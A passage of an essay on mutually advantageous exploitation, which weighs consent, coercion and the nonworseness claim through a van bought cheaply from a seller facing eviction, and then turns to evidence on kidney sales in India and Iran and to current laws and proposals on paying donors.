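| $2,600 | $3,400 | $3,500 | $100 | $6,900 |
| $6,000 | $0 | $3,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |

The pressure is far greater at the fair price, because that offer is so much better than eviction. Complaints that an offer is too good to refuse have the same problem. The IEET essay discusses a woman in India who accepts $3,000, more than ten times her yearly factory wage, to be a surrogate mother. Some critics say that such a large payment invalidates her consent, but they can't also object that it is unfairly low.

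The burden falls when the user offers more, but only because it includes what the seller loses by accepting. Pointing to the burden therefore repeats the objection that $2,600 is a bad price, and doesn't identify a separate defect in the seller's consent.

### Coercion and the right to walk away

Ferguson, following Robert Nozick's work, defines coercion as getting someone to do something through a credible threat that would be impermissible to carry out. A man who finds a woman drowning has a duty to save her. If he demands a fortune first, he is threatening to break that duty, so her agreement to pay isn't valid consent.

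The user's only threat is not to buy the van, which would be coercion only if the user had a duty to buy it. Ferguson accepts that duties to help extend beyond immediate danger, perhaps to someone whose work is slowly ruining her health. The user might also have a duty to prevent an eviction that would put a family on the street in winter, if that were easy to do. But Ferguson doesn't think everyone who offers unfair terms has a duty to make a deal. Without such a duty, threatening to walk away is permissible, and consent given because of that threat is valid unless something else is wrong.

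*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) gives two cases that support part of this view. In both, the owner of a struggling nightclub lets a customer into the VIP area to avoid losing $1,000 in profit. The customer has threatened to stop coming in one case, and to spread false rumours about the club in the other. Dougherty thinks the owner's consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second. The owner is equally desperate in both, so desperation cannot explain the difference. The difference depends on whether the customer is morally permitted to make the threat, and the van user looks more like the customer who threatens to stop coming.

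The same cases weaken another part of Ferguson's argument. He says that unfairness cannot invalidate consent because, unlike fraud or a wrongful threat, it does not interfere with deliberation. His example is a well-paid academic who takes an underpaid side job to fund her photography. But the club owner can think just as clearly about the rumours as about the boycott. If a wrongful threat can invalidate consent without interfering with deliberation, Ferguson needs another reason why an unfair offer cannot.

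Dougherty argues that consent is normally invalid when someone gets it by attaching a penalty to refusal and the person consenting has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty changed her incentives. His theory covers penalties rather than offers. For exploitative offers, he suggests starting with whether the person has a complaint about receiving the offer. The van seller probably doesn't, since she was glad that someone called and her objection is to the low price. So his suggestion leaves it unclear whether her consent is invalid.

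A user's right to walk away also does not by itself give them the right to threaten to do so. Blackmailers often threaten to do things they have a right to do. Kiener and Patterson describe a 1954 case, *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke*, in which a creditor got a debtor to agree to pay by threatening criminal charges over an unrelated matter. People may collect debts and report crimes, but the court held that using the threat of a report to force payment made the agreement void. Wertheimer distinguished more generally between the morality of an act and the morality of proposing it as part of a bargain. A definition of coercion based only on the threatened act misses this kind of case.

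Kiener and Patterson think some hard bargains are wrong in a similar way. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract. Its regular supplier has the part in stock but, realising how urgent the need is, demands five times the usual price. Kiener and Patterson call this coercive. On their account, people who get consent by exploiting someone's vulnerability disqualify themselves from relying on it. Like the supplier, the van user learned of an emergency and set the price to take advantage of it.

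The supplier didn't cause the emergency, and if it had charged the usual price, there would be nothing to object to. The objection must therefore be to how the supplier used the emergency, and the price is a large part of that. If Kiener and Patterson are right, unfairness helps to explain why the consent is defective. Ferguson thinks the reverse, that unfairness becomes a wrong only when something else has invalidated the consent.

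Someone who agrees with Ferguson can answer that the supplier had no duty to sell the part and was just driving a hard bargain. Kiener and Patterson allow businesses to bargain aggressively with each other, though they expect more of a business dealing with consumers. A private van sale doesn't fit neatly into either category. Their supplier example gives a reason to doubt that the right to walk away settles the matter, but it doesn't show that the van seller was coerced.

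### No acceptable alternative

Thomas Aquinas worried that when people borrow out of necessity, their consent is not fully voluntary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's history of the just price. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has developed a modern version of this idea, in which a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she has no alternative that is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being.

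*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells an example of two women in two cities. Daisy wants to leave her city and nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily, only because crossing the surrounding desert would kill her. Wendy cannot cross the fence around her city, but she is happy there and would stay anyway, so she stays voluntarily even though she is not free to leave.

Colburn points out that the person's beliefs matter too. A bank manager who opens a safe at gunpoint acts non-voluntarily even if the gun turns out to be empty. Likewise, the van seller's choice could be non-voluntary if her landlord would have waited a week but she didn't know it.

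Colburn also argues that only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose welfare she treats as her own, should make an alternative unacceptable. Otherwise, someone who rescues a drowning baby because no other choice is morally acceptable would not be acting voluntarily. Olsaretti disagrees in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply* and thinks the moral character of the options should also count. Eviction could be unacceptable on either view, though a week on a friend's sofa might not be. This is the defect most likely to apply to the van seller.

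But having no acceptable alternative probably does not make consent invalid. Kiener and Patterson quote Wertheimer's argument that we hope never to have cancer, but if we do, we want to be able to authorise surgery. A rule that desperate people cannot validly consent would take away their power to improve their situation.

If a non-voluntary choice made consent invalid, some fair sales would be ruled out too. Suppose $5,200 is a fair price for a quick sale of the van. The seller would still accept it only because of the eviction, since with more time she would hold out for more. Her choice would be just as non-voluntary as it is at $2,600, so nobody could buy the van at $5,200 either.

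Olsaretti treats voluntariness as a necessary condition for holding people responsible for their choices, which includes making them bear some of the resulting losses. This suggests that the seller's agreement may give the user permission to take the van without making her solely responsible for the $3,400 she lost.

### Accepting an offer and waiving a complaint

Ferguson's paper appeared in a 2025 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply yet, but other work on consent suggests some possible replies.

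*Consenting under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin 2023) defends the view that consent can be partly valid. Ferguson's example is a man who threatens to flick a woman's ear unless she gives him a bite of her sandwich. The threat is wrong but trivial, so perhaps it weakens her consent without destroying it. Ferguson says his argument could allow for this in two ways. The wrong of an unfair deal might shrink as the consent becomes more valid, or consent might remove the wrong completely once its validity passes some threshold. He prefers a threshold but doesn't say where it lies. The van seller's consent could be valid enough to transfer ownership of the van but not to excuse the price, unless the same threshold applies to both.

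The more serious difficulty is that someone can accept an offer without waiving her complaint about it. Suppose the seller writes back, "I'll take it because I have to, but you know this is a rotten price." She has agreed to sell the van for $2,600 while complaining about the price. The will theory implies that she could waive her complaint, but not that she did so by saying yes.

According to Maastricht University's *What is coercion?* (2025), consent is usually thought to matter because it signals a choice, and people cannot complain about an outcome they chose. The paper denies that consent is just another kind of choice. If that is right, we cannot assume that the seller consented to unfair treatment merely because she chose $2,600 over eviction.

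An act can also be justified and still leave someone with a complaint. Dougherty gives the example of a person who kicks a bystander because a gunman will otherwise shoot him. The kick is justified, but the bystander has a legitimate complaint, and the kicker owes an apology. The bystander did not consent, so the case doesn't refute Ferguson. But it does show that the seller could have a complaint even if it is permissible for the user to buy the van.

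Ferguson could reply that agreeing on a price settles what each side owes. If the seller could still claim a fair price after signing, the user would immediately owe her another $3,400, and nobody could rely on a bargain. This seems right about the money, since she cannot sell for $2,600 and then bill the user for the rest.

But she may still object to how the user treated her. The user knew about the eviction, could have paid $6,000 and still gained from the deal, and insisted on $2,600. Her consent to the sale did not include consent to the user's refusal to offer more. Ferguson would have to show that agreeing to the sale also excuses that refusal. Even if it does, her consent may not excuse the assistant that negotiated the price.

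## Whether an unfair deal can be worse than no deal

Even if the seller never waived her complaint about the price, the user can also argue that they didn't have to buy her van at all. If they had scrolled past her advertisement, she would have been $100 worse off, and few people would have blamed them. It seems strange that buying the van, which helps her, could be worse than ignoring her advertisement.

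Wertheimer named this defence the nonworseness claim, though he rejected it. In his original statement, which Faraci (2019) quotes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, it comes from someone accused of exploitation. This person points out that he had a right not to deal and that the other side gained. He concludes that "it can't be seriously wrong for me to engage in an unfair transaction". For the van, the argument runs as follows:

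1. The user may refuse to buy the van.
2. Buying it for $2,600 is better for both the user and the seller than no sale. Both agree to it, and nobody else is worse off.
3. A deal like that is morally no worse than no deal (the nonworseness claim).
4. An act that is morally no worse than a permissible act is also permissible.
5. So the user may buy the van for $2,600.

Philosophers call this the paradox of exploitation, because each premise looks plausible and yet many people think that paying $2,600 is wrong.

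| Option | Seller's gain | User's gain | Common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $0 | $0 | Permissible |
| Sale at $2,600 | $100 | $4,400 | Wrong |
| Sale at $6,000 | $3,500 | $1,000 | Permissible |

The common view is that making no deal with the seller is permissible but making an unfair one is wrong, even though no deal is the worst option for her. The philosopher Brian Berkey explains in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?* that people object to exploitation out of concern for the exploited, and that the same concern makes it hard to accept that we would act better by leaving them alone.

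### Denying that the user may refuse

One response is to reject premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that we could accept the nonworseness claim and think less of people who do nothing, instead of thinking better of exploiters. Someone who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster may be no worse than the people who stayed at home, but perhaps those people should have helped.

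In some cases refusing to deal is clearly wrong. Berkey describes a man who has a dose of a drug that cost him $10. A woman will die without it, and nobody else needs it. He sells it to her for 90 percent of everything she earns for the rest of her life. She agrees and is better off, but he had no right to keep the drug from her, so even someone who accepts the nonworseness claim can say that he wronged her.

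It is much harder to believe that the user had a duty to buy a van. *The Exploitation Problem* (Horton, 2019) describes the dilemma. If exploiting people is wrong even when they would otherwise suffer, it seems we should leave them to suffer. We can apparently avoid that conclusion only by accepting very demanding duties to vulnerable people.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may be more willing to give up premise 1. According to Faraci, Adam Bailey argues that they should reject the nonworseness claim because it conflicts with their commitment to doing the most good. If only the best option is permissible, buying at $2,600 can be better than not buying and still be wrong, but then refusing to buy is wrong too. Faraci replies that few consequentialists today are this strict, and that most accept that some good acts go beyond duty.

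Rescue cases are also poor evidence about the van. Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell discuss a boat owner who charges a drowning person $10,000 for a place on board. Faraci thinks charging that price is wrong even apart from any duty to rescue. He may be right, but most people think the owner has that duty, so their reaction to the case doesn't show whether the price would be wrong without the duty. Finding out requires cases such as the van, where refusing is plainly permissible, though people are likely to be less sure of their verdicts about them.

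### Two meanings of "morally worse"

Faraci argues that "morally worse" can describe either a result or an act. A result is worse if it contains less of what matters, and an act is worse if it is more wrong. People who find the nonworseness claim obvious are probably thinking of results. It is surely better for the seller to pay her rent and have $200 left than to face eviction.

The argument conflates the two meanings of "no worse". If the phrase refers to results, premise 3 is plausible but premise 4 is doubtful, because a good result doesn't always make an act permissible. If it refers to wrongness, premise 4 is trivially true, but premise 3 then assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, that underpaying the seller is no more wrong than refusing to buy.

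Someone could also deny premise 3, read as a claim about results, by counting fairness as part of what makes a result good. Faraci's main example is an owner who hires a very poor employee on unfair terms, and Berkey (2020), in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation*, assigns numbers to it. The job raises the owner's well-being from 500 to 520 and the employee's from 40 to 42, below the 50 required for his basic needs. Other terms would have left the owner at 512 and the employee at 50. Faraci thinks the actual result could be less fair than no job.

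But to call it worse overall, we would have to think that the unfairness matters more than the employee's gain. In the van case, we would have to prefer the seller's eviction to an unfair sale, and she would surely disagree. Outsiders would also have a reason to stop the sale, which Faraci thinks they should not do.

It is easier to accept that the sale has the better result and reject premise 4. Suppose a surgeon can save five patients by killing another for his organs. Five survivors are better than one, and letting the five die is permissible, but most people think the killing is wrong. Ferguson objected in 2016 that principles like this are inconsistent, because they can forbid us to bring about more of what they exist to promote. Faraci replies that this objection assumes only results matter. A duty to act fairly may concern how we treat people, without requiring us to produce as much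 fairness as possible.

The surgeon's case is not a close match for the user's, however, because the surgeon kills a patient. A defender of the paradox could limit premise 4 to acts that improve on a permissible act without making anyone worse off against their will. The killing would then not be a counterexample, but the premise would still cover the van sale.

### How a fair option can make an unfair one wrong

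Horton's all or nothing problem challenges even the narrower premise. In his example, a building is about to collapse on two children, and you can save them only by letting it crush your arms. The sacrifice is so great that you are permitted to stay away. But if you do accept the injury, you can save both children as easily as one. Saving only one then seems wrong, even though it is far better for that child than staying away and no worse for the other, who dies in either case.

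Suppose two children are in danger. Saving only one is heroic if the other is out of reach, but wrong if you could save both without any extra sacrifice. So whether an act is permissible can depend on what else you could have done, and not just on how it compares with doing nothing.

The same may be true of the van. A user with only $2,600 can do no better for the seller than buy at that price, but one who could pay $6,000 has a third option, which is to pay more, and the seller can ask why they didn't.

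Ferguson built this idea into a weaker version of the nonworseness claim. He holds only that when two people could make a deal that benefits both, at least one such deal is morally better than no deal. This lets us rank the sale at $6,000 first, no sale second and the sale at $2,600 last. He also argues that a fair price always lies between the two reservation prices, unless one side already owes the other something. For a user who can't pay more than $2,600, a fair price would then be between $2,500 and $2,600. Faraci objects that Ferguson's solution doesn't adequately capture the thought that made the original claim attractive, which is that an unfair benefit is better than being fairly left in poverty.

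The comparison with the children is imperfect, though, because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from the rescuer, while paying $6,000 costs the user $3,400 more than paying $2,600. The user can give that $3,400 as a reason for choosing the lower price. To reject this reason, we have to say that the seller had a better claim to the money, which requires a theory of fair prices. The all or nothing problem can explain how an unfair sale could be wrong when refusing is not, but it doesn't establish that $2,600 is unfair. Horton thinks the two puzzles need different solutions.

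His rescue case also seems to lead to terrible advice. If saving neither child is permissible and saving one is wrong, then someone who isn't going to save both apparently ought to save neither. By the same reasoning, a user who won't pay a fair price ought to leave the seller to face eviction.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing but If Not All Next Best or Nothing*, answers with conditional permissions, which depend on what a person isn't going to do. You ought to save both children or neither. But if you aren't going to save both, you may save one, although saving only one is still wrong given all your options. Likewise, a user who isn't going to pay a fair price for the van may still buy it for less, but the seller still has a complaint.

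This seems a sensible way to avoid the bad advice without excusing the user. It doesn't permit a stingy user to pay whatever they like, because there are many prices between $2,600 and $6,000. If the user would pay $4,000 rather than lose the van, their unwillingness to pay $6,000 doesn't make it permissible to insist on $2,600.

### A duty that applies only if you buy

We still need to explain why the user would owe a fair price to someone they were free to ignore. Many philosophers answer that the user has a conditional duty to pay a fair price if they buy. The user can comply by paying $6,000 or by not buying, and breaks the duty only by buying at an unfair price. So premise 1 can be true while the conclusion is false.

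Faraci traces several objections Zwolinski has raised to such duties. In 2007, Zwolinski argued that critics of low wages had yet to justify these duties. In 2008, he argued that the duties are unfair to the person who makes the deal. The van's buyer is already doing more for the seller than they have to, so it seems odd that helping her a little should create a duty to help her more. By 2012, he and Powell accepted that dealing with people can create new duties but held that the other side can waive them, which is the argument about consent again.

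Faraci agrees that some conditional duties would be bizarre. He imagines a rule that you must give 10 percent of your income to charity, but only if you give anything at all. If the reason to give is that people need help, it is hard to see why giving a little should mean you have to give more.

But unlike someone giving to charity, the user keeps nearly all of the gain the sale creates. Before the deal, there was no gain to divide fairly. Wertheimer made the same point when he rejected the nonworseness claim. The point is a good answer to the charge that conditional duties punish generosity, because the seller's complaint is about how much the user kept. Faraci thinks Zwolinski's objection has more force against accounts like Snyder's, which base the duty on the other person's need.

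Consequentialists can accept a conditional duty too. Faraci constructs a theory in which the relative importance of fairness and welfare depends on the available options. Fairness takes priority if one option does at least as well as the others on every value, but welfare takes priority if every option sacrifices something.

Paying $2,600 is wrong because the user can pay $6,000, which creates the same total gain and divides it fairly. An outsider who can only block or allow the sale must sacrifice either fairness or the seller's welfare, and should allow it. Faraci admits that he chose these priorities to get the answers he wanted. Even so, the theory shows that someone who judges acts by their results can consistently think that the user should not pay $2,600 and that nobody should stop the sale.

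### Buying from someone who needs the money less

If the user's only duty is to pay a fair price, they can comply by avoiding desperate sellers. They could buy a similar van from a financially comfortable owner for $6,000 and leave this seller without a sale.

Berkey examines this problem by adding a second applicant to the job example. Applicant A is very poor through no fault of his own and applicant B is fairly well off, but they would do the job equally well.

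| Owner's choice | Owner | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nobody | 500 | 40 | 200 |
| Hire B at a fair wage | 512 | 40 | 210 |
| Hire A at an unfair wage | 520 | 42 | 200 |
| Hire A at a fair wage | 512 | 50 | 200 |

If all that matters is fairness between the owner and whoever she hires, she does wrong by hiring A for an unfair wage but not by hiring B. Every employer could avoid wrongdoing by passing over A, who would stay poor while people like B got richer.

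Berkey suggests that if the owner hires someone, and other things are equal, she may also have a duty to choose A and pay him fairly. She may have good reasons to hire nobody, such as wanting to spend the money on something else. But those are not reasons to choose B over A, since paying a fair wage leaves her at 512 whichever of them she hires.

One could object that A has no complaint if the owner hires B, since he would have none if she hired nobody. Berkey points out that this has the same structure as the argument from the nonworseness claim. Someone who rejected that argument as a defense of low wages can't simply rely on it here.

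His view allows a modified nonworseness claim. If you have no duty to benefit any badly off people, it can't be wrong to benefit some of them through a consensual deal that harms nobody else. Exploitation is then wrong at least partly because the exploiter fails to benefit badly off people as much as they should. The case against paying $2,600 for the van therefore depends on the user having some duty to benefit people in the seller's position, even if it is only a duty to choose them when buying a van anyway. Berkey offers this as a possibility to take seriously, but it applies only when other things are equal. That limits it a good deal, because two used vans are rarely identical and a buyer often doesn't know which owner needs the money more.

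### Blaming the buyer but not the bystander

Suppose two people answer the seller's advertisement. Ana hears about the deadline, decides buying a van is too much trouble, and hangs up. Ben pays $2,600. The seller got nothing from Ana and is glad that Ben called, yet only Ben has broken the duty to deal fairly.

Part of the reply is that someone can do more good for a person than others do and still wrong her. Ben helped the seller pay her rent, but he also used her deadline to keep $3,400 that she would have received at the ordinary price. Ana kept nothing. Promises work in a similar way. A friend who promises to help you move all day and leaves after an hour has done more for you than a friend who never offered, but only the first has broken a promise. The comparison isn't perfect, because you might have asked someone else if your friend had not promised, while Ben's call left the seller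 no worse off. But it shows that we are used to duties that people can avoid by not getting involved.

Ana may also be open to criticism. Her right to refuse is easy to defend if she didn't want a van or couldn't afford one, but harder to defend if she wanted the van, would have gained $1,000 by paying $6,000, and hung up only because the seller wouldn't accept $2,000.

When someone has a duty to help, the people left out can have complaints as serious as those of the person exploited. Berkey changes his drug example so that ten people need the single dose. All ten beg the owner to accept 90 percent of their future income for it. The owner accepts one offer, and the other nine people die. Berkey argues that all ten have a complaint, and that the nine may have stronger complaints because each would rather have been exploited.

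One objection is that the owner wrongs all ten by making the proposal but exploits only the person he chooses. Berkey replies that the owner already had a duty to all ten to provide the dose to one of them at a reasonable price. This reply is convincing in the drug case, but it depends on the owner's duty to provide the dose to someone. If Ana really was free to hang up, the seller has no similar complaint against her.

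Blaming Ben could still have bad effects. If people learn that they can avoid criticism by staying away from desperate sellers, some will, and the seller would then lose even the $100. An assistant that declines to help with an unfair deal could have the same effect. That is a reason to press Ben to pay more without driving him away, but it doesn't make $2,600 a fair price.

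## Kidney sales: whether having the option to sell can hurt the poor

The van seller ends up $100 better off by assumption. Real people who sell something to pay a debt may not end up better off, and then we can explain what went wrong without a theory of mutually advantageous exploitation. Kidney sales are a useful check because researchers have asked sellers years later how they were doing.

### Sellers in Chennai

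In 2002 Madhav Goyal and colleagues published a survey of 305 people in Chennai, in southern India, who had sold a kidney an average of about six years earlier. Most of the figures here come from *Selling a Kidney to Escape Desperate Poverty Does Not Succeed*, a summary of the study. Sellers expected an average of $1,410 and received $1,070. Ninety-six percent had sold to pay off debts, and 216 of those 292 people were still in debt when surveyed. Average family income had fallen from $660 a year to $420, mainly because of the effects on sellers' health. According to HealthDay's *Kidney Sellers Don't Improve Their Health or Wealth* (2002), the share of sellers living below the poverty line rose from 54 to 71 percent. The philosopher Simon Rippon reports in *Imposing options on people in poverty* (2014) that 79 percent would not recommend that others sell a kidney.

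If the operation caused the whole fall in income, the loss of $240 a year would have used up the $1,070 in about four and a half years. But the survey had no comparison group. Families with similar debts who kept their kidneys may have become poorer too, and people probably sell a kidney when their finances are already getting worse. Sellers who did well may also have moved away, and the interviewers would not have found them.

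*Poor Indians worse off after selling kidney* points out that the sales took place despite a legal ban. A seller who is paid $340 less than promised in an illegal sale can hardly sue for the rest. Goyal's team also learned that some husbands had forced their wives to sell, which still happens. In *Laila's story* (Nouran, 2026), a 31-year-old Afghan woman says her husband made her sell a kidney two years ago, telling her they could stop worrying about bread and rent for a while. Her remaining kidney is now badly infected.

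Newer research has also found poor financial results for sellers. *Why do people sell their kidneys?*, a 2024 review of interview studies, found no sellers who had achieved financial freedom, and describes people who fell into new debt and became too unwell to earn as they had before. Losing a kidney isn't usually this harmful when the care is good. *Psychosocial Health and Quality of Life Among Living Kidney Donors*, a 2026 study from a hospital in South India, compared donors with non-donors of the same age, sex and social background. Donors scored lower on physical functioning and emotional well-being, but the two groups had similar overall scores for physical and mental health, and most donors had no regrets. This suggests that much of the harm in Chennai came from the sellers' poverty and their treatment in the trade.

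### Iran's legal market

Iran set up its system of paid donation in 1988 and is the only country with a legal market. *Kidneys for Sale* (Moeindarbari and Feizi, 2022) describes how it works in Mashhad. A non-profit foundation pairs each seller with the first patient in the queue who has the same blood type and compatible tissue. The two sides may negotiate a price above the official minimum. The government pays for the operation, a year of medical cover for the seller and a fixed reward of 10 million rials, which has fallen in value from about $1,200 to $150.

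In 436 sales between 2011 and 2018, the average price was about $4,400, less than two years' pay at the minimum wage. Most sellers were poor, young married men, but the buyers were not especially rich either, and 47 percent of them were unemployed. Ambagtsheer, Columb and colleagues (2022) object in *Kidneys for Sale?* that haggling makes the price depend on how well each side bargains. Moeindarbari and Feizi did find that better-educated sellers got more, but only about $26 for each extra year of schooling.

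Iranian sellers' opinions of the deal depend heavily on when and where they are asked. Heidary Rouchi, Mahdavi-Mazdeh and Zamyadi (2009), in *Compensated Living Kidney Donation in Iran*, surveyed 600 donors, nearly all unrelated to the recipient, before they left hospital. They found that 86.5 percent were completely satisfied and 1.5 percent felt regret. The researchers concede that this is not the best time to ask, since nobody had yet lived with the results. Zargooshi (2001), in *Iranian kidney donors*, questioned 100 donors and found that 75 percent said they had not achieved their goals at all and 76 percent thought the country should ban kidney sales. But Zargooshi worked in Kermanshah, a depressed region, and many of his sellers had their operations before the government regulated payments. A smaller study of 60 donors, cited in *A fair exchange*, falls in between, with 78 percent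 satisfied and 22 percent regretful.

There is little medical follow-up of people who sell a kidney. Fallahzadeh, Jafari and colleagues (2013) examined kidney donors in Shiraz for *Comparison of Health Status and Quality of Life*. They found small amounts of protein in the urine, an early warning sign of kidney disease, in 35 percent of the paid donors they examined and in none of those who had donated to relatives. But only 15 percent of the paid donors took part, and those with symptoms may have been more likely to come for the free examination. The paid donors had better kidney filtration on average than the related donors, perhaps because they were younger.

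Together, these studies are a good reason to doubt that selling a kidney gets people out of poverty. They can't show how much the sale contributed to the sellers' later trouble, because none of them followed equally indebted people who didn't sell. People who registered as sellers in Mashhad but never found a match would be a good comparison group.

### Taking away someone's best option

Even if most sellers end up poor and unwell, a ban may not help them. Radcliffe-Richards, Daar and colleagues (1998), in *The case for allowing kidney sales*, argue that people who choose to sell must think all their other options are worse. The more terrible we think it is to sell a kidney, the more terrible those other options must be, and a ban leaves people with only those. They compare a ban to bulldozing slums to end slum dwelling. To protect sellers, they think we should relieve their poverty or, failing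 that, control the trade.

Some people reply that the poor don't understand the risks. Radcliffe-Richards (1996) had already answered that anyone who can't understand the risk of selling a kidney can't understand the risk of donating one either, and that the remedy for ignorance is counselling. This is a fair answer about the surgery, but sellers can also be wrong about the money. Sellers in Chennai expected $1,410 and an end to their debts, which made selling look like their best option, and most got neither. Good counselling would have to include what happened to earlier sellers.

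Kidney sales also tend to continue under a ban. Ambagtsheer and colleagues cite research suggesting that prohibition pushes sales further underground, exposes sellers to more violent recruiters and discourages sellers from reporting harm because they could be prosecuted.

### How an extra option can hurt

Rippon thinks opponents of a ban are wrong to assume that people are worse off if they lose what they regard as their best option. He gives the example of a cashier working at night at a rural filling station, who is safer without a key to the safe because a robber has no reason to threaten someone who can't open it. If the cashier had the key during a robbery, handing over the money would be his best option, but he would be better off if he had never had the key.

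Rippon argues that a legal kidney market would put poor people in a similar position. At the moment, a landlord can ask a tenant why she hasn't sold her van, but not why she hasn't sold a kidney. Once selling is legal and common, she would have to justify keeping the kidney. Relatives could blame her for refusing to sell, a court might deny her bankruptcy protection, and a welfare office might count the kidney as an asset.

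Suppose a man owes a moneylender $1,000. With no kidney market, the lender accepts $20 a month, since he can't get the money faster. Then kidneys start to sell for $1,500, and the lender demands the whole debt at once and threatens to take the man's house if he doesn't pay. Selling a kidney is now the man's best choice. He keeps the house and has $500 left, but he would rather have kept his kidney and gone on paying $20 a month.

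The no-deal baseline doesn't capture this loss, because it compares selling with refusing to sell after the market has changed how the lender behaves. By that comparison the sale benefits the man, and the price can even be fair. His complaint is about having the option to sell, so it is a complaint about the law or the market rather than the buyer, who could not restore the man's old position by refusing to deal.

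Some evidence suggests that lenders behave this way. Rippon quotes the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, who interviewed 30 sellers in Chennai and found that all were back in debt. Cohen suggested that moneylenders may collect more aggressively in neighbourhoods where many people sell kidneys, so some debt crises might not have happened without the option to sell. This is a hypothesis based on a small number of interviews. Kidney selling could also have spread in those neighbourhoods because lenders there were already harsh.

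The philosopher Debra Satz makes a related argument about credit in her 2010 book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*. According to The India Forum's *India's Organ Donation System Fails Its Own Ideals*, she counts kidney markets among "noxious markets", which rely on desperation and poor information. She argues that if lenders can treat a kidney as collateral, people willing to sell one become safer borrowers. When there is only so much money to lend, more of it goes to them, and people who refuse to put up a kidney find it harder to borrow, even though they never took part in the market. This can happen without anyone bullying a borrower. The argument is weaker where lenders can easily raise more money, because lending more to one group then needn't mean lending less to the other.

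### Would a regulated market create the same pressure?

Semrau (2014), in *The best argument against kidney sales fails*, replies that Rippon conflates two kinds of pressure. If a family presses someone specifically to sell a kidney, removing the option removes the pressure. But if someone needs cash and decides that selling a kidney is the best way to get it, removing the option leaves the pressure in place and takes away a way to relieve it.

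This distinction is helpful, but the moneylender's case fits neither side of it. He asks only for cash, but he asks for it now because he knows the man has a kidney to sell. Removing the option to sell would relieve the pressure on the man, even though nobody had mentioned a kidney.

Semrau also argues that sales would be rare in a well-designed market. Under the proposal he defends, a government agency is the only buyer, pays a fixed price of perhaps $100,000, and buys only from people in the region where the patients live. About 35,000 people joined the American waiting list in 2012, so roughly one person in 9,000 would sell each year. Many more would apply, so a lender couldn't count on any particular debtor being accepted. In Chennai, by contrast, most buyers came from elsewhere, so a few slums supplied kidneys to a much larger population.

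Selling would become more common than the annual figure suggests. After 30 years at that rate, about one person in 300 would have sold a kidney. If all the sellers came from the poorest tenth of the population, about one in 30 people in that group would have sold one. That is the worst case, and a price of $100,000 would surely attract some better-off sellers. But it is close to the rate in Kalai, in Bangladesh, where an estimated 2 to 3 percent of people have sold a kidney. Islam and Gasper (2016) describe kidney selling as routine among the poorest groups in some parts of the country.

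Another objection is that Rippon's argument would forbid too much. People can also come under pressure to sell their labour, so he needs to explain why kidneys are special. He says that it is important to control what others do to our bodies, and that the surgery carries a risk of death, about 1 in 3,000, which would fall mostly on the poor. Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024), in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, answer that two years of crop work in the United States is riskier than giving a kidney. A Mexican worker who could legally take such a job might also face pressure to move his body thousands of kilometres, yet few people would say that he is better off without the option.

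Moving to California is a poor analogy for having an organ removed, since a farm worker can go home. Their better point is that a law could exempt kidneys from means-testing, which lets the state refuse help to anyone who still has something to sell. They also cite the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who observed that American women may legally sell their eggs, yet it isn't clear that they face much pressure to do so. An exemption would protect people from welfare offices and bankruptcy courts, but not from relatives or moneylenders.

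Iran allows only people between 18 and 40 to sell a kidney, so researchers could test who is right by comparing debtors just under and just over 40. If Rippon is right, lenders and relatives should press the younger group harder, and if Satz is right, the older group should have more trouble borrowing. If neither difference appeared, the case against a ban would be much stronger, at least for a regulated market. Researchers should also ask people who could sell but haven't whether they want the option, because Zargooshi's 76 percent in favour of a ban had all given up a kidney already, and most were disappointed with the result.

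### The price and the sale itself

A higher price would answer some of these objections and leave others untouched.

| Objection | Would a higher price answer it? |
|---|---|
| Sellers get too little | Yes |
| Sellers don't get what they were promised | No; they need a reliable payer |
| Sellers get poor care afterwards | Only if they can buy good care with the money |
| Lenders and relatives press people to sell | No; they would have more to gain |
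| The poor take nearly all the risk | Partly, if better-off people also sell |
| Selling an organ is degrading | No |

A fair price for a kidney is hard to name because nearly every country bans kidney sales. Moeindarbari and Feizi cite an estimate that paying each living donor $15,000 would end the American shortage. That is a reasonable starting point for the United States under Wertheimer's test, which defines a fair price as the one a competitive market would produce. Rippon accepts that a high minimum price would prevent one kind of exploitation, but points out that people could still sell a kidney because they are desperate.

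Others object to selling at any price. Thomas George, in *The case against kidney sales*, argues that doctors should expose patients to risk only for their own medical benefit. That would also rule out unpaid donation, so he distinguishes the two by motive, saying that a donor acts out of regard for the recipient and a poor seller acts from financial compulsion. Rippon, by contrast, doubts that selling organs is wrong in itself, because it is hard to explain why it would be without also condemning gifts. *The Morality of Kidney Sales* weighs the seller's dignity against the harm done by protecting it, citing an estimate that the kidney shortage caused 982,000 premature deaths in the United States between 1988 and 2017.

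### Current law and proposals

Selling a kidney is illegal everywhere except Iran, according to *The broker also told me that I will not have problems*, a study of a village in Nepal. The main American proposal to pay donors is the *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025). It would give anyone who donates a kidney to a stranger a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, starting with operations after December 31, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2687 (119th) Bill Overview*. The American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026) shows the bill still in committee on May 27, with 17 Republican and 30 Democratic cosponsors. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

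Other American bills would help donors without paying for the kidney. One would cover up to $5,000 of a donor's unreimbursed costs, according to the Niskanen Center's *Saving lives and money by incentivizing living organ donation*. Another, the Living Donor Protection Act, would stop insurers from penalising donors. A Senate committee scheduled it for consideration in February 2026, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Living Donor Protection Act Reaches Senate HELP Committee Markup* (2026).

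In England, *A fair exchange* proposed in 2023 that a public body should pay donors. *An Even Fairer Exchange*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests keeping the interviews that already screen donors for coercion and adding long waiting periods before the operation and again before payment.

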